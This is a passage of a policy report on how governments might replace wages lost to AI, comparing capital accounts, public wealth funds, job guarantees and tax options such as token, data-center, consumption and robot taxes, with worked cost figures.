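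If shares return 5% a year after inflation, a $1,000 deposit grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. If the family also adds the full $5,000 every year, the child would have roughly $143,000. Most of the benefit therefore goes to children whose parents can save, unless the public deposits are much larger.

Anthropic would make the accounts permanent and extend them in stages to every working-age adult, starting with young adults entering work and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving, and policymakers could make part of the deposits in AI companies' shares. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* relays a report that senior Trump administration officials have discussed putting AI shares into the existing children's accounts.

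The deposits have to begin before wages fall, partly because they need time to grow. Suppose a government puts $5,000 a year into an account for the 50-year-old, who then permanently loses a $60,000 salary. The table compares an account opened 20 years before the loss, one opened a year before it, and a flat payment, assuming a 5% return after inflation.

| | Flat payment | 20-year-old account | One-year-old account |
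|---|---|---|---|
| Balance when the wage stops | none | $165,300 | $5,000 |
| Yearly income if the holder spends only the return | $12,000 | $8,270 | $250 |
| Share of $60,000 replaced | 20% | 14% | 0.4% |
| Yearly income if the holder spends the balance by 65 | $12,000 | $15,930 | $480 |
| Share of $60,000 replaced | 20% | 27% | 0.8% |

The older account is worth about as much as the flat payment, but both fall far short of the old salary. The new account is worth almost nothing. Depositing $5,000 a year for each of the roughly 210 million Americans aged 18 to 64 would cost about $1 trillion a year, so the government would have spent about $20 trillion by the time the older account roughly matched the flat payment.

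Share prices are the other reason to start early. If investors see that machines are replacing workers, they will bid up shares in the companies that own the machines, and only people who already hold those shares will gain from that rise. If AI shares tripled as wages collapsed, an account holding only those shares would rise from $165,300 to $496,000, enough to replace about 80% of the salary until 65. The one-year-old account would still replace only 2.4%. The bet on AI shares could also fail, as it could for a worker who buys them privately.

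Anthropic concedes that its plan would not cushion job losses that happen soon. The 50-year-old needs money now and has only 15 years left for an account to grow, so capital accounts mostly protect people who are young today. Early withdrawals also reduce later growth, so taking out $20,000 for a course in the tenth year would leave the account about $32,600 smaller in the twentieth.

### A public wealth fund

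In a public wealth fund, the government holds the assets for everyone and pays out some of the return. Nobody can sell their share or spend it too soon, and a newborn has the same claim as a pensioner. OpenAI proposed such a fund in April 2026 to give a stake to every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets," as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the announcement of the company's policy paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

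Senator Sanders's bill has the most detailed design. It would require a company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, data centers, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics to issue new shares to a government fund until the fund held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and choose board members.

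Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to Fortune (2026), and Columbia Gorge News calculates a payment of about $1,045 per person, or 1.7% of the 50-year-old's old salary. To pay every adult $12,000, the fund would have to hold about $64 trillion, nine times the estimate. It might grow that large in the case it is meant for. If AI companies became ten times as valuable because they had replaced most workers, the fund would pay more than $10,000 per person, so it would act as a hedge against falling wages.

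Finding the cash would be harder than the estimate suggests. The bill would bar any payout that required the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mostly from dividends. Fast-growing technology companies usually pay out well under 1% of their value a year. At 0.5%, a $7 trillion fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person. The commissioners could use their votes to demand larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

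The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would let Congress spend the fund's money on direct payments or on health care, education and housing. Direct payments can end up small when lawmakers have that choice, as happened in Alaska. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* puts the state's fund at over $89 billion, and 5% of that would be about $6,000 for each resident. Alaskans got $1,000 each in 2025 because the legislature uses most of the yearly draw to run the state.

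**Voluntary stakes.** President Trump has discussed companies giving up stakes voluntarily, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was in early talks about one. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give every American about $9, and the same payout rate on a 5% stake would give them about $22.

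The administration already holds shares in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, and a February 2025 executive order called for a national wealth fund. But as of July, the White House had published no details of any AI stake, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Shares held by the Treasury would not by themselves entitle citizens to anything.

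**The government as owner and regulator.** Axios points out that a government with shares in AI companies gains when they grow, which could make it reluctant to restrain them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and difficulty making a profit. Sanders's bill would bar the fund from rescuing failing companies and let the government's directors put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit. That would help protect workers and the public, but any profit given up for safety would lower the value of the fund and so reduce the payments.

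The Congressional Research Service adds that companies or their shareholders might challenge a compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. It also reports that several large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40% of the S&P 500's value. A fund holding only AI shares would concentrate the public's money in a sector that may be overpriced.

A broader fund avoids much of this. Norway's, built from oil revenue, invests only abroad and owns small stakes in thousands of companies. The German economist Giacomo Corneo has proposed that governments borrow cheaply, buy shares around the world and pay citizens the difference between the return and the interest. If the difference were two percentage points, paying each American $1,000 a year would take a fund of about $17 trillion, all of it borrowed. A global fund would gain less from an AI boom than a narrower one, but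 its owner would have less reason to treat American AI firms leniently.

### A guaranteed job

A job guarantee would replace lost wages with wages from a public job. Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for one in September 2026, which her office describes in *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026). Every adult who wanted work would have a legal right to a public job with health care and union rights. The federal government would pay for the jobs, and local bodies would organize work such as care for children and the elderly, public transit and environmental repair.

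A federal job guarantee would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Full-time, that is $52,000 a year, or 87% of the 50-year-old's old salary, far more than any other option here would replace.

It would also pay $12,000 a year more than the $40,000 job the worker took after the layoff, so the worker would have good reason to quit. In 2024 about half of American jobs paid less than $25 an hour. Supporters want the guarantee to force private employers to raise pay. Some employers would, but others would close or buy machines, which would send more people to the public program.

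Sperling's $75,000 per job is a reasonable guess at the cost with benefits, materials and supervision. If unemployment reached 10% and all 17 million jobless people signed up, the program would cost about $1.3 trillion a year. At 25%, it would cost $3.2 trillion, the same as paying every adult $12,000. Those figures leave out anyone who would leave a private job to join.

The resolution would not create a program by itself. Senator Cory Booker and Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman have a separate bill for a pilot, described in NJFAC's *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot*. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, outlines a third approach, a Work Protection Administration that would give grants to cities, unions and nonprofits to create jobs. An AI tax whose rate rose with unemployment would pay for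 it. The program could therefore grow in a crisis, but it would not give anyone a right to a job.

Governments can hire quickly. The Civil Works Administration, a New Deal agency that began in November 1933, had about four million people at work two months later. Its successor, the Works Progress Administration, employed more than three million at its peak in 1938, but that was only about a third of the people then out of work. Both relied heavily on construction, where crews can start work with little training, unlike in dementia care.

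In the 1970s, federal grants under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act paid for roughly 750,000 local public jobs at their height. Some cities used the money for workers they would have hired anyway, and Congress ended the public jobs in the early 1980s. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of labor programs in *What Works?* (2018) and found that public jobs did little to help participants find ordinary work later, and sometimes hurt their chances. That is a serious criticism if the jobs are meant to lead back to private employment, but it matters less in scenario (c), where there may be no private jobs to return to.

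Two newer studies are more encouraging. India guarantees rural households 100 days of paid manual work a year. The state of Andhra Pradesh made the program's payments more reliable in randomly chosen areas covering some 20 million people, and Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the effects. Poor households' earnings rose about 13%, mostly because private employers paid more, and private employment did not fall. In the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, the state offered a job to every resident who had been unemployed for a year or more. Only about a hundred people took part. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that they had higher incomes, more structure in their days and more contact with other people, and that long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply.

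If AI can do most work more cheaply than people, a guaranteed job may mean paying someone more to do what a machine could do. Sperling argues that many useful jobs are missing only because nobody pays for them. He counts one school psychologist for every 1,127 pupils and eight million students in schools without a counselor, and he expects families to keep wanting a person to comfort a frightened parent or child. Anthropic also favors more public spending on this kind of work if unemployment passes its historical peaks, because the spending would fill existing shortages.

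This seems right for several million jobs but is much less certain for 40 million, and a laid-off bookkeeper may be a poor carer for someone with dementia. A job guarantee also does nothing for people too ill to work, so it would need cash payments alongside it.

### What happens to people without work

Cash may not be enough if people need work for more than income. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, compares groups who already live without ordinary jobs.

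Studies of factory closures show that losing a job harms life satisfaction and mental health more than the lost income explains, and the harm grows the longer people are out of work. Their day-to-day moods suffer less, which suggests that the harm lies in how they judge their lives. When unemployed people reach retirement age and are no longer expected to work, their well-being can rise even though their income and routine haven't changed.

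Most people who chose to retire are content, though some retirees lose mental sharpness or a sense of purpose. Volunteering and other activities reduce those risks. Most lottery winners keep working even after large wins. In Sweden, David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $500,000 earned roughly $5,000 less a year.

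Lottery winners kept working when jobs were available and their friends also worked. This shows that people value work when they can get it, but not how they would feel if hardly anyone had a job. Evidence from unemployed people may also exaggerate the harm of widespread job loss, because much of their distress comes from falling short of what others expect. Chan and colleagues think those expectations could change over time, but would probably persist while some people had jobs and others didn't. A slow, uneven loss of work could therefore hurt people more than a quick, widespread one that came with a decent income.

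Public employment of citizens in the Gulf states is the closest existing example of a job guarantee. In 2001 the public sector employed more than 60% of the citizen workforce in most of these countries, and 90% in the United Arab Emirates. People in such jobs can have high well-being, but they come to expect pay that private employers won't match, and they depend on the state remaining able to provide it. Financially dependent spouses face a similar problem, since their partner can stop supporting them and leaving is hard. So would a population living on a yearly payment that a legislature could cut.

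Chan and colleagues conclude that income payments are valuable but far from sufficient, and that it matters a great deal whether people chose to stop working. For the 50-year-old, $12,000 a year would be too little to live on as before, and it would not change the fact that they didn't choose to stop.

### Plan for this now, or deal with ordinary layoffs first?

People who think this planning is a distraction have some support in current evidence. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread AI disruption in the labor market as of July 2026. Displaced workers already lose years of pay, and existing programs cover little of it, so lawmakers' attention to a world without work comes partly at the expense of fixes that would help people this year. Sperling also objects on moral grounds that even a policy that is neutral about whether people work gives up too early on something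 they need. He would spend the money creating jobs.

Some of the loudest calls for preparation come from AI companies, which would rather discuss sharing future wealth than limits on what they build today, but that doesn't make their argument wrong. Anthropic's point that accounts must start before the damage is visible follows from simple arithmetic. If the accounts started only once the evidence satisfied everyone, they would come too late to help most of the people affected. Marinescu's Digital Dividend, a small payment that the government could raise later, rests on similar reasoning.

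Some of the four mechanisms need a long head start and others don't, which narrows the disagreement. Cash is the fastest. Congress approved pandemic payments on March 27, 2020, and tens of millions of households had the money in their bank accounts within three weeks, but many people who did not file tax returns waited months. A complete list of whom to pay and where to send the money would be cheap to build now and useful in any recession.

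Capital accounts and wealth funds need early money, so here the two sides compete for the same dollars. Deposits of a trillion dollars a year would be more than a thousand times the annual cost of the old Trade Adjustment Assistance program. A smaller start is easier to defend. If wages never collapse, a worker who has received $500 a year for 20 years will have about $16,500 toward retirement, and the government will have spent about $100 billion a year.

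## Who would pay, and would the money be there?

Taxes on wages pay for most social insurance, so the money runs short just as more people need it. Suppose a country's wage bill is $10 trillion, and a 1% payroll tax raises the $100 billion it needs for benefits. AI then cuts the wage bill by 10% and doubles claims. The tax now raises $90 billion against claims of $200 billion, and to close the gap the rate would have to rise to

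$200 billion / $9 trillion = 2.2%

A country could afford that. But if the wage bill fell by half and claims rose tenfold, the rate would have to be 20%. Every increase also makes people more expensive to employ relative to machines, which gives firms another reason to automate.

The rest of the budget has the same weakness. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) calculate that individual income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of US federal revenue in 2024. Some of that income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, so the share from taxes on labor is somewhat smaller.

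### How much growth would bring in

National income could grow while wages shrink. In the earlier example of 100 people, output rises from $8 million to $10 million while wages fall from $5 million to $1 million. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, put the average federal tax rate across all households at 20.6%, but assume that the tax system would collect only about 15% of the extra capital income that AI generates. If we tax wages at the first rate and capital income at the second, federal revenue rises by $76,000, to about $1.56 million, while workers lose $4 million in wages.

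To replace half the lost wages, the government would have to tax the owners' $9 million at about 36%. So the economy would have the money, provided owners didn't respond by investing less or moving their profits.

Projections for the United States show a similar gap. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion (3.3%) to federal revenue in 2030. The expected deficit that year is about ten times that amount (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026).

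In the bleakest 30-year scenario modeled by Dynan and her co-authors, AI permanently displaces many workers and all the extra income goes to capital owners, yet federal debt still ends up below official projections by 49% of GDP. If the same income went to well-paid workers as well as owners, the reduction would be 94% of GDP, because the government taxes wages more heavily. Neither figure includes the cost of new help for displaced workers. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, published an estimate that the costs of displacement could use up 15% to 40% of the new revenue, and more than all of it if everyone also received $3,000 a year.

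ITIF (2026), a think tank that favors rapid adoption of new technology, argues that AI will neither reduce labor's share of income nor destroy the tax base. That is plausible in scenarios (a) and (b), where most people keep working, but in scenario (c) AI would do both.

### Charging employers for their own layoffs

American unemployment insurance already charges employers more if they lay people off, a practice called experience rating. Many states keep an account for each firm and calculate

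reserve ratio = (taxes the firm has paid − benefits its former workers have drawn) / taxable payroll

A firm with a low ratio pays a higher tax rate. Economists like the principle because a firm that pays for its layoffs will consider their cost before making them. Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole showed in 2008 that, in a simple model, the right layoff tax equals the benefits the laid-off worker receives.

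Actual charges fall far short of that. States must in effect tax at least the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, and some, including California, stop there. In such a state, with a top rate of 5.4%, a firm would pay at most $378 a year per worker. If a firm with 100 employees laid off 40, who drew $10,000 each, it would pay at most $22,680 a year for its remaining 60 workers and need almost 18 years to cover the $400,000. It would pay even less if it replaced more of its staff. With only ten people left, it would pay at most $3,780 a year.

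A firm already at the top unemployment insurance tax rate pays nothing extra for its next layoff. Robert Topel estimated in 1983 that this subsidy to layoffs accounted for about 30% of temporary-layoff unemployment. Firms below that rate see their taxes rise just after a downturn. Using Florida's records, Andrew Johnston found that these increases substantially reduced hiring and had no effect on layoffs.

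That side effect would be especially harmful with AI, since the clearest damage so far is to young people whom firms never hired. A firm that stops hiring has no layoffs to pay for. A translation agency that closes because its customers now use free software would owe a large bill it couldn't pay. Higher ceilings would still make sense for large, profitable firms that cut staff, but they could cover only part of the cost.

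### Taxing profits and capital

If AI moves income from workers to owners, the obvious response is to tax owners more. American law currently taxes labor income more heavily than capital income. Dynan and colleagues report that federal taxes take only about 6% of the return on a new machine that earns just enough to cover its cost of funding. Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor.

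Economists worry that such taxes discourage investment, but this is less of a concern for taxes on exceptional profits. Suppose investors need an 8% return to build a data center and it earns 30%. Economists call the extra 22 percentage points rent, and investors would still have built the data center if the government had taken most of it. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments should tax rents heavily wherever they can identify them. Identifying them is hard, because part of a 30% return may compensate investors for the risk of earning nothing.

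The money may also come too late. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which one company controls AI. When AI first starts to replace people, the company's profits grow more slowly than displaced workers' losses, so the government can't cover those losses with a profits tax alone. It also has to tax the engineers and other workers whose pay AI raises. Later, the profits alone are large enough. A tax on AI profits would therefore raise least in the early years, when the 50-year-old needs help.

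There might also be little profit to tax. Price and Suresh examine what happens if AI is available to everyone at roughly what it costs to run. Competitors then cut their prices, customers get the gains, and corporate tax receipts can fall.

ITIF mainly worries that capital taxes would push investment abroad and reduce research. This is a serious risk for a country acting alone, but many possible reforms would barely affect where firms build. For example, heirs owe no income tax on gains that built up before they inherited, and Congress could end that rule without making data centers more expensive.

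### Taxing AI itself

Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would charge large AI companies either 2% of the value of the tokens they sell (the units of text in which they measure usage) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as unemployment rises above that. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless its sponsors introduce it again. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use.

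A tax rate that rises with unemployment is useful because revenue would grow when claims did, but the tax base is small. Suppose a firm replaces a bookkeeper on $60,000 with software that costs $2,000 a year. The government loses $9,180 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, along with the bookkeeper's income tax. A 3% tax on the software raises $60. If the firm keeps all its savings as profit, the ordinary 21% corporate tax raises about $13,100.

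A 3% tax on AI sales would need about $730 billion in taxable sales to fund the $22 billion version of wage insurance, which covers half the pay gap for two years. Casar wants to fund public jobs, which would cost much more. If unemployment reached 10%, hiring 17 million people would cost $1.3 trillion, and no realistic tax rate on AI sales would raise that much.

Lawmakers have proposed other versions. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), released by Senator Ron Wyden, would put a low single-digit percentage tax on the gross receipts of American data centers. Companies that use their own data centers have no such receipts, so the staff proposes estimating a minimum from costs such as electricity, wages and equipment. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour, which would raise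 $1.76 billion a year according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI only when consumers use it, because a tax on business use raises the cost of everything made with AI and leads firms to choose costlier ways of working just to avoid the tax. Casar wants the tax to discourage some business use. An op-ed in The American Prospect says that the tax should both slow job loss and fund jobs. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, reply that these aims conflict, because a tax high enough to stop firms from using AI collects little.

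### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood think consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue as wages lose importance. They calculate the most that a government could ever collect from taxes on labor, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of output that goes to capital, and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and labor gets two thirds of output, a labor tax can raise at most 50% of output. If labor gets a tenth, the maximum is under 10%. American governments together collect about 25% of GDP. If labor's share fell below about 29%, a labor tax could not raise that much, even at the revenue-maximizing rate of almost 88%.

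A consumption tax applies to spending from any source of income. With a 25% tax on purchases, someone who spends $100 gets $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax, whether the $100 came from a salary or from shares in a chip company. The tax also doesn't penalize saving, since it takes the same proportion whenever people spend. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes.

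The tax would fall hard on people with low incomes, who spend everything they get. A flat payment can fix this. With a 25% tax and a $5,000 payment, anyone who buys less than $20,000 of goods a year comes out ahead. Someone like the 50-year-old living on savings would still lose out, because they have already paid income tax on that money. Owners who reinvest their gains might not pay the tax for decades.

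Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow but worries more about displaced workers than about the tax system. In his *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that most countries already tax both consumption and capital. He sees taxing capital owners as a way to keep the public's trust in the economic system, which may be worth more than the investment the tax discourages. He would use the money to subsidize many kinds of work instead of paying everybody a basic income.

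Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which autonomous AI systems use most resources for their own purposes and people buy little of what the systems produce. A tax on human spending would then leave most of the economy untaxed, and the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best tax rate is about 4% a year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future.

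### Borrowing, and owning a share

Borrowing suits scenario (a), where wages recover and can repay the debt. The federal government, which lends to states when their unemployment funds run out, already has debt of about 101% of GDP, which is heading for 175% in 30 years. Even with the 49-point improvement from AI in Dynan and colleagues' bleakest scenario, the debt would still reach 126%. If wages never recover, the government ends up with both the debt and the shortfall.

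A public wealth fund takes decades to build, but its income would probably rise as revenue from wage taxes fell. Dynan and her co-authors add that firms work hard to report lower profits to tax authorities but want to pay their owners more.

### Writing the tax rise into law in advance

Robert Shiller, who proposed livelihood insurance, also proposed "inequality insurance" in *The New Financial Order*. The government would decide now how much taxes on the rich should rise if inequality grew, before anyone knew who would gain. An opinion article in Gulf Times applies the idea to AI. Each year, the government would set taxes on the top 1% so that their share of after-tax income never rose above today's level. If the group's share of pretax income grows from s₀ to s, the extra tax rate needed to undo the change is

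1 − s₀ / s

The table assumes that the top 1% start with 20% of pretax income, as in the article.

| Share of the top 1% | Extra tax rate on their income |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 80% |

These rates come on top of the taxes that fund ordinary government, so the article concedes that full insurance would be impossible in the worst case. In the middle of the table, where the top share rises to 30%, the tax would redistribute about a tenth of national income, or roughly $10,000 for every American adult. The 50-year-old could make up half of a $20,000 pay gap this way without having to prove what caused it.

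The article argues that Congress would find it politically difficult to cut a widely felt benefit, as it has with Social Security. But the benefit would not be widely felt until inequality had risen, and by then the people facing the higher tax rates would have far more money to spend on politics. Congress's recent record isn't encouraging, since it passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025 that increased inequality, and it let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse. Dynan and colleagues think public shareholdings would be more durable, because giving away shares would face larger legal and political obstacles than changing a tax rate, which takes only a narrow majority.

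The government also has to be able to collect the tax. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025, and taxing rents or estimating a data center's receipts takes skilled auditors. Sales to consumers are much easier to check.

### Should governments slow automation down?

Taxes on automation might do some good even if they raised very little. Suppose AI costs a worker $10,000 of income this year but, through cheaper goods and a new trade, leaves the same worker $12,000 better off in one year, five years from now. Someone who could borrow at 3% would come out slightly ahead. Displaced workers usually can't borrow, because lenders want proof of a wage. A worker who has to cut spending from $40,000 to $30,000 now, and can spend $52,000 later, will probably be worse off overall, because each dollar matters more to a household with less to spend.

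Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi show in *Inefficient Automation* that the market therefore automates too quickly when workers take time to change occupations and can't borrow while they do. In their model, a government should slow automation even if it doesn't want to redistribute income, and slowing it still helps when social insurance is generous. Bayraktar notes that economists have known since the 1980s about such failures in markets without full insurance.

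Two other papers also support a temporary delay rather than a permanent ban, but for different reasons. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo find that temporary taxes on new technology or trade can be worthwhile because they give workers time to adjust. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles assume that the government cannot tailor taxes to each type of worker. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine workers and others, so it helps while today's routine workers are still employed. Their best tax is about 5% in the first decade, 2% in the second and under 1% in the third, and it ends once those workers have retired.

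The models mostly describe robots and routine jobs, and their results depend on workers being able to move into other trades. If AI took over those trades as well, a delay would postpone the loss and give people longer to save, but it wouldn't help them adjust. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that steering technology toward helping workers also becomes ineffective once labor has lost most of its value.

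In the milder scenarios of Dynan and her co-authors, AI raises GDP by about 5% after ten years, or half a percentage point a year. Delaying those gains by one year would reduce output by roughly $160 billion in each later year until growth caught up. Covering half of the lasting wage loss for the 1.1 million workers displaced in a year would be a one-time cost of about $131 billion. Compensating workers looks cheaper than delaying AI's gains for everyone, if the government can find the right people and will keep paying them. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low taxes on investment, argues that most of the benefit of new technology goes to people other than its inventors, so a tax on AI would hurt many people besides AI's owners.

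A company can serve American customers from a data center in another country. The Wyden staff leave open how to treat foreign data centers, and Tax Foundation analysts said this could push construction overseas, according to Leddy. A tax on sales to American customers would avoid the problem, though American firms that use AI would still compete with foreign rivals who don't pay the tax.

A token tax is poorly targeted because it costs the same whether a nurse uses AI to read a chart or a firm uses it to replace a translator. In the payroll data, jobs for young people shrank where AI did the work for them and held steady or grew where people worked alongside it. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) accepts that governments may need new revenue but opposes taxing AI use to get it. Casar's bill tries to target job cuts in one case, by taxing companies that run freely downloadable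 models only if they use them to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. Officials would then again have to prove why a job disappeared.

At the tax rates now proposed, neither the benefit nor the harm of slowing AI would be large. The $60 tax on the bookkeeper's software, for example, would not change the firm's decision. A better first step is to end the tax advantage that machines have over workers. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo have found that the United States taxes investment in equipment and software much less than labor. Ending that advantage would slow only the automation that is profitable because of the tax code, and slowing that automation would sacrifice the least output.

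### Countries without AI firms

Most countries have no large AI company to tax or own, but they can tax what their residents buy. More than 170 countries have a value-added tax, a consumption tax that firms collect at each stage of production. The Philippines has charged 12% on digital services from foreign companies since June 2025.

That helps least where the lost jobs served foreign customers. The Philippines has well over a million people in call centers and other outsourced office work. If an American bank replaces a Manila call center with AI, the AI is sold in the United States, and the Philippines loses the wages, the income tax on them and the dollars the work brought in. It usually can't tax the AI company's profits either, because most tax treaties allow that only when a company has a fixed place of business in the country.

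Some governments have taxed the local revenue of foreign technology firms instead, but the United States treats these taxes as discriminatory. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton study a country that imports AI from a seller with market power, a problem Jackson and Kanik describe as different from their own. That country has to compensate its displaced workers from the gains that remain after the foreign seller sets its price.

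The other option is to buy shares abroad, as rich countries such as Norway already do. This is much harder for a poor country. If a country with an income of $4,000 a person saved 1% of it every year for ten years and earned a 5% return, it would have about $500 a person. Paying out 4% of that each year would give each resident $20, or perhaps $60 if the shares tripled in value. Borrowing to buy more shares would probably lose money, since many poor governments pay more in interest than shares are likely to return.

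AI companies could promise to share exceptional profits worldwide through what Korinek and Lockwood call windfall clauses, but these are voluntary. The Casar, Sanders and Wyden proposals would all spend their revenue in the United States.
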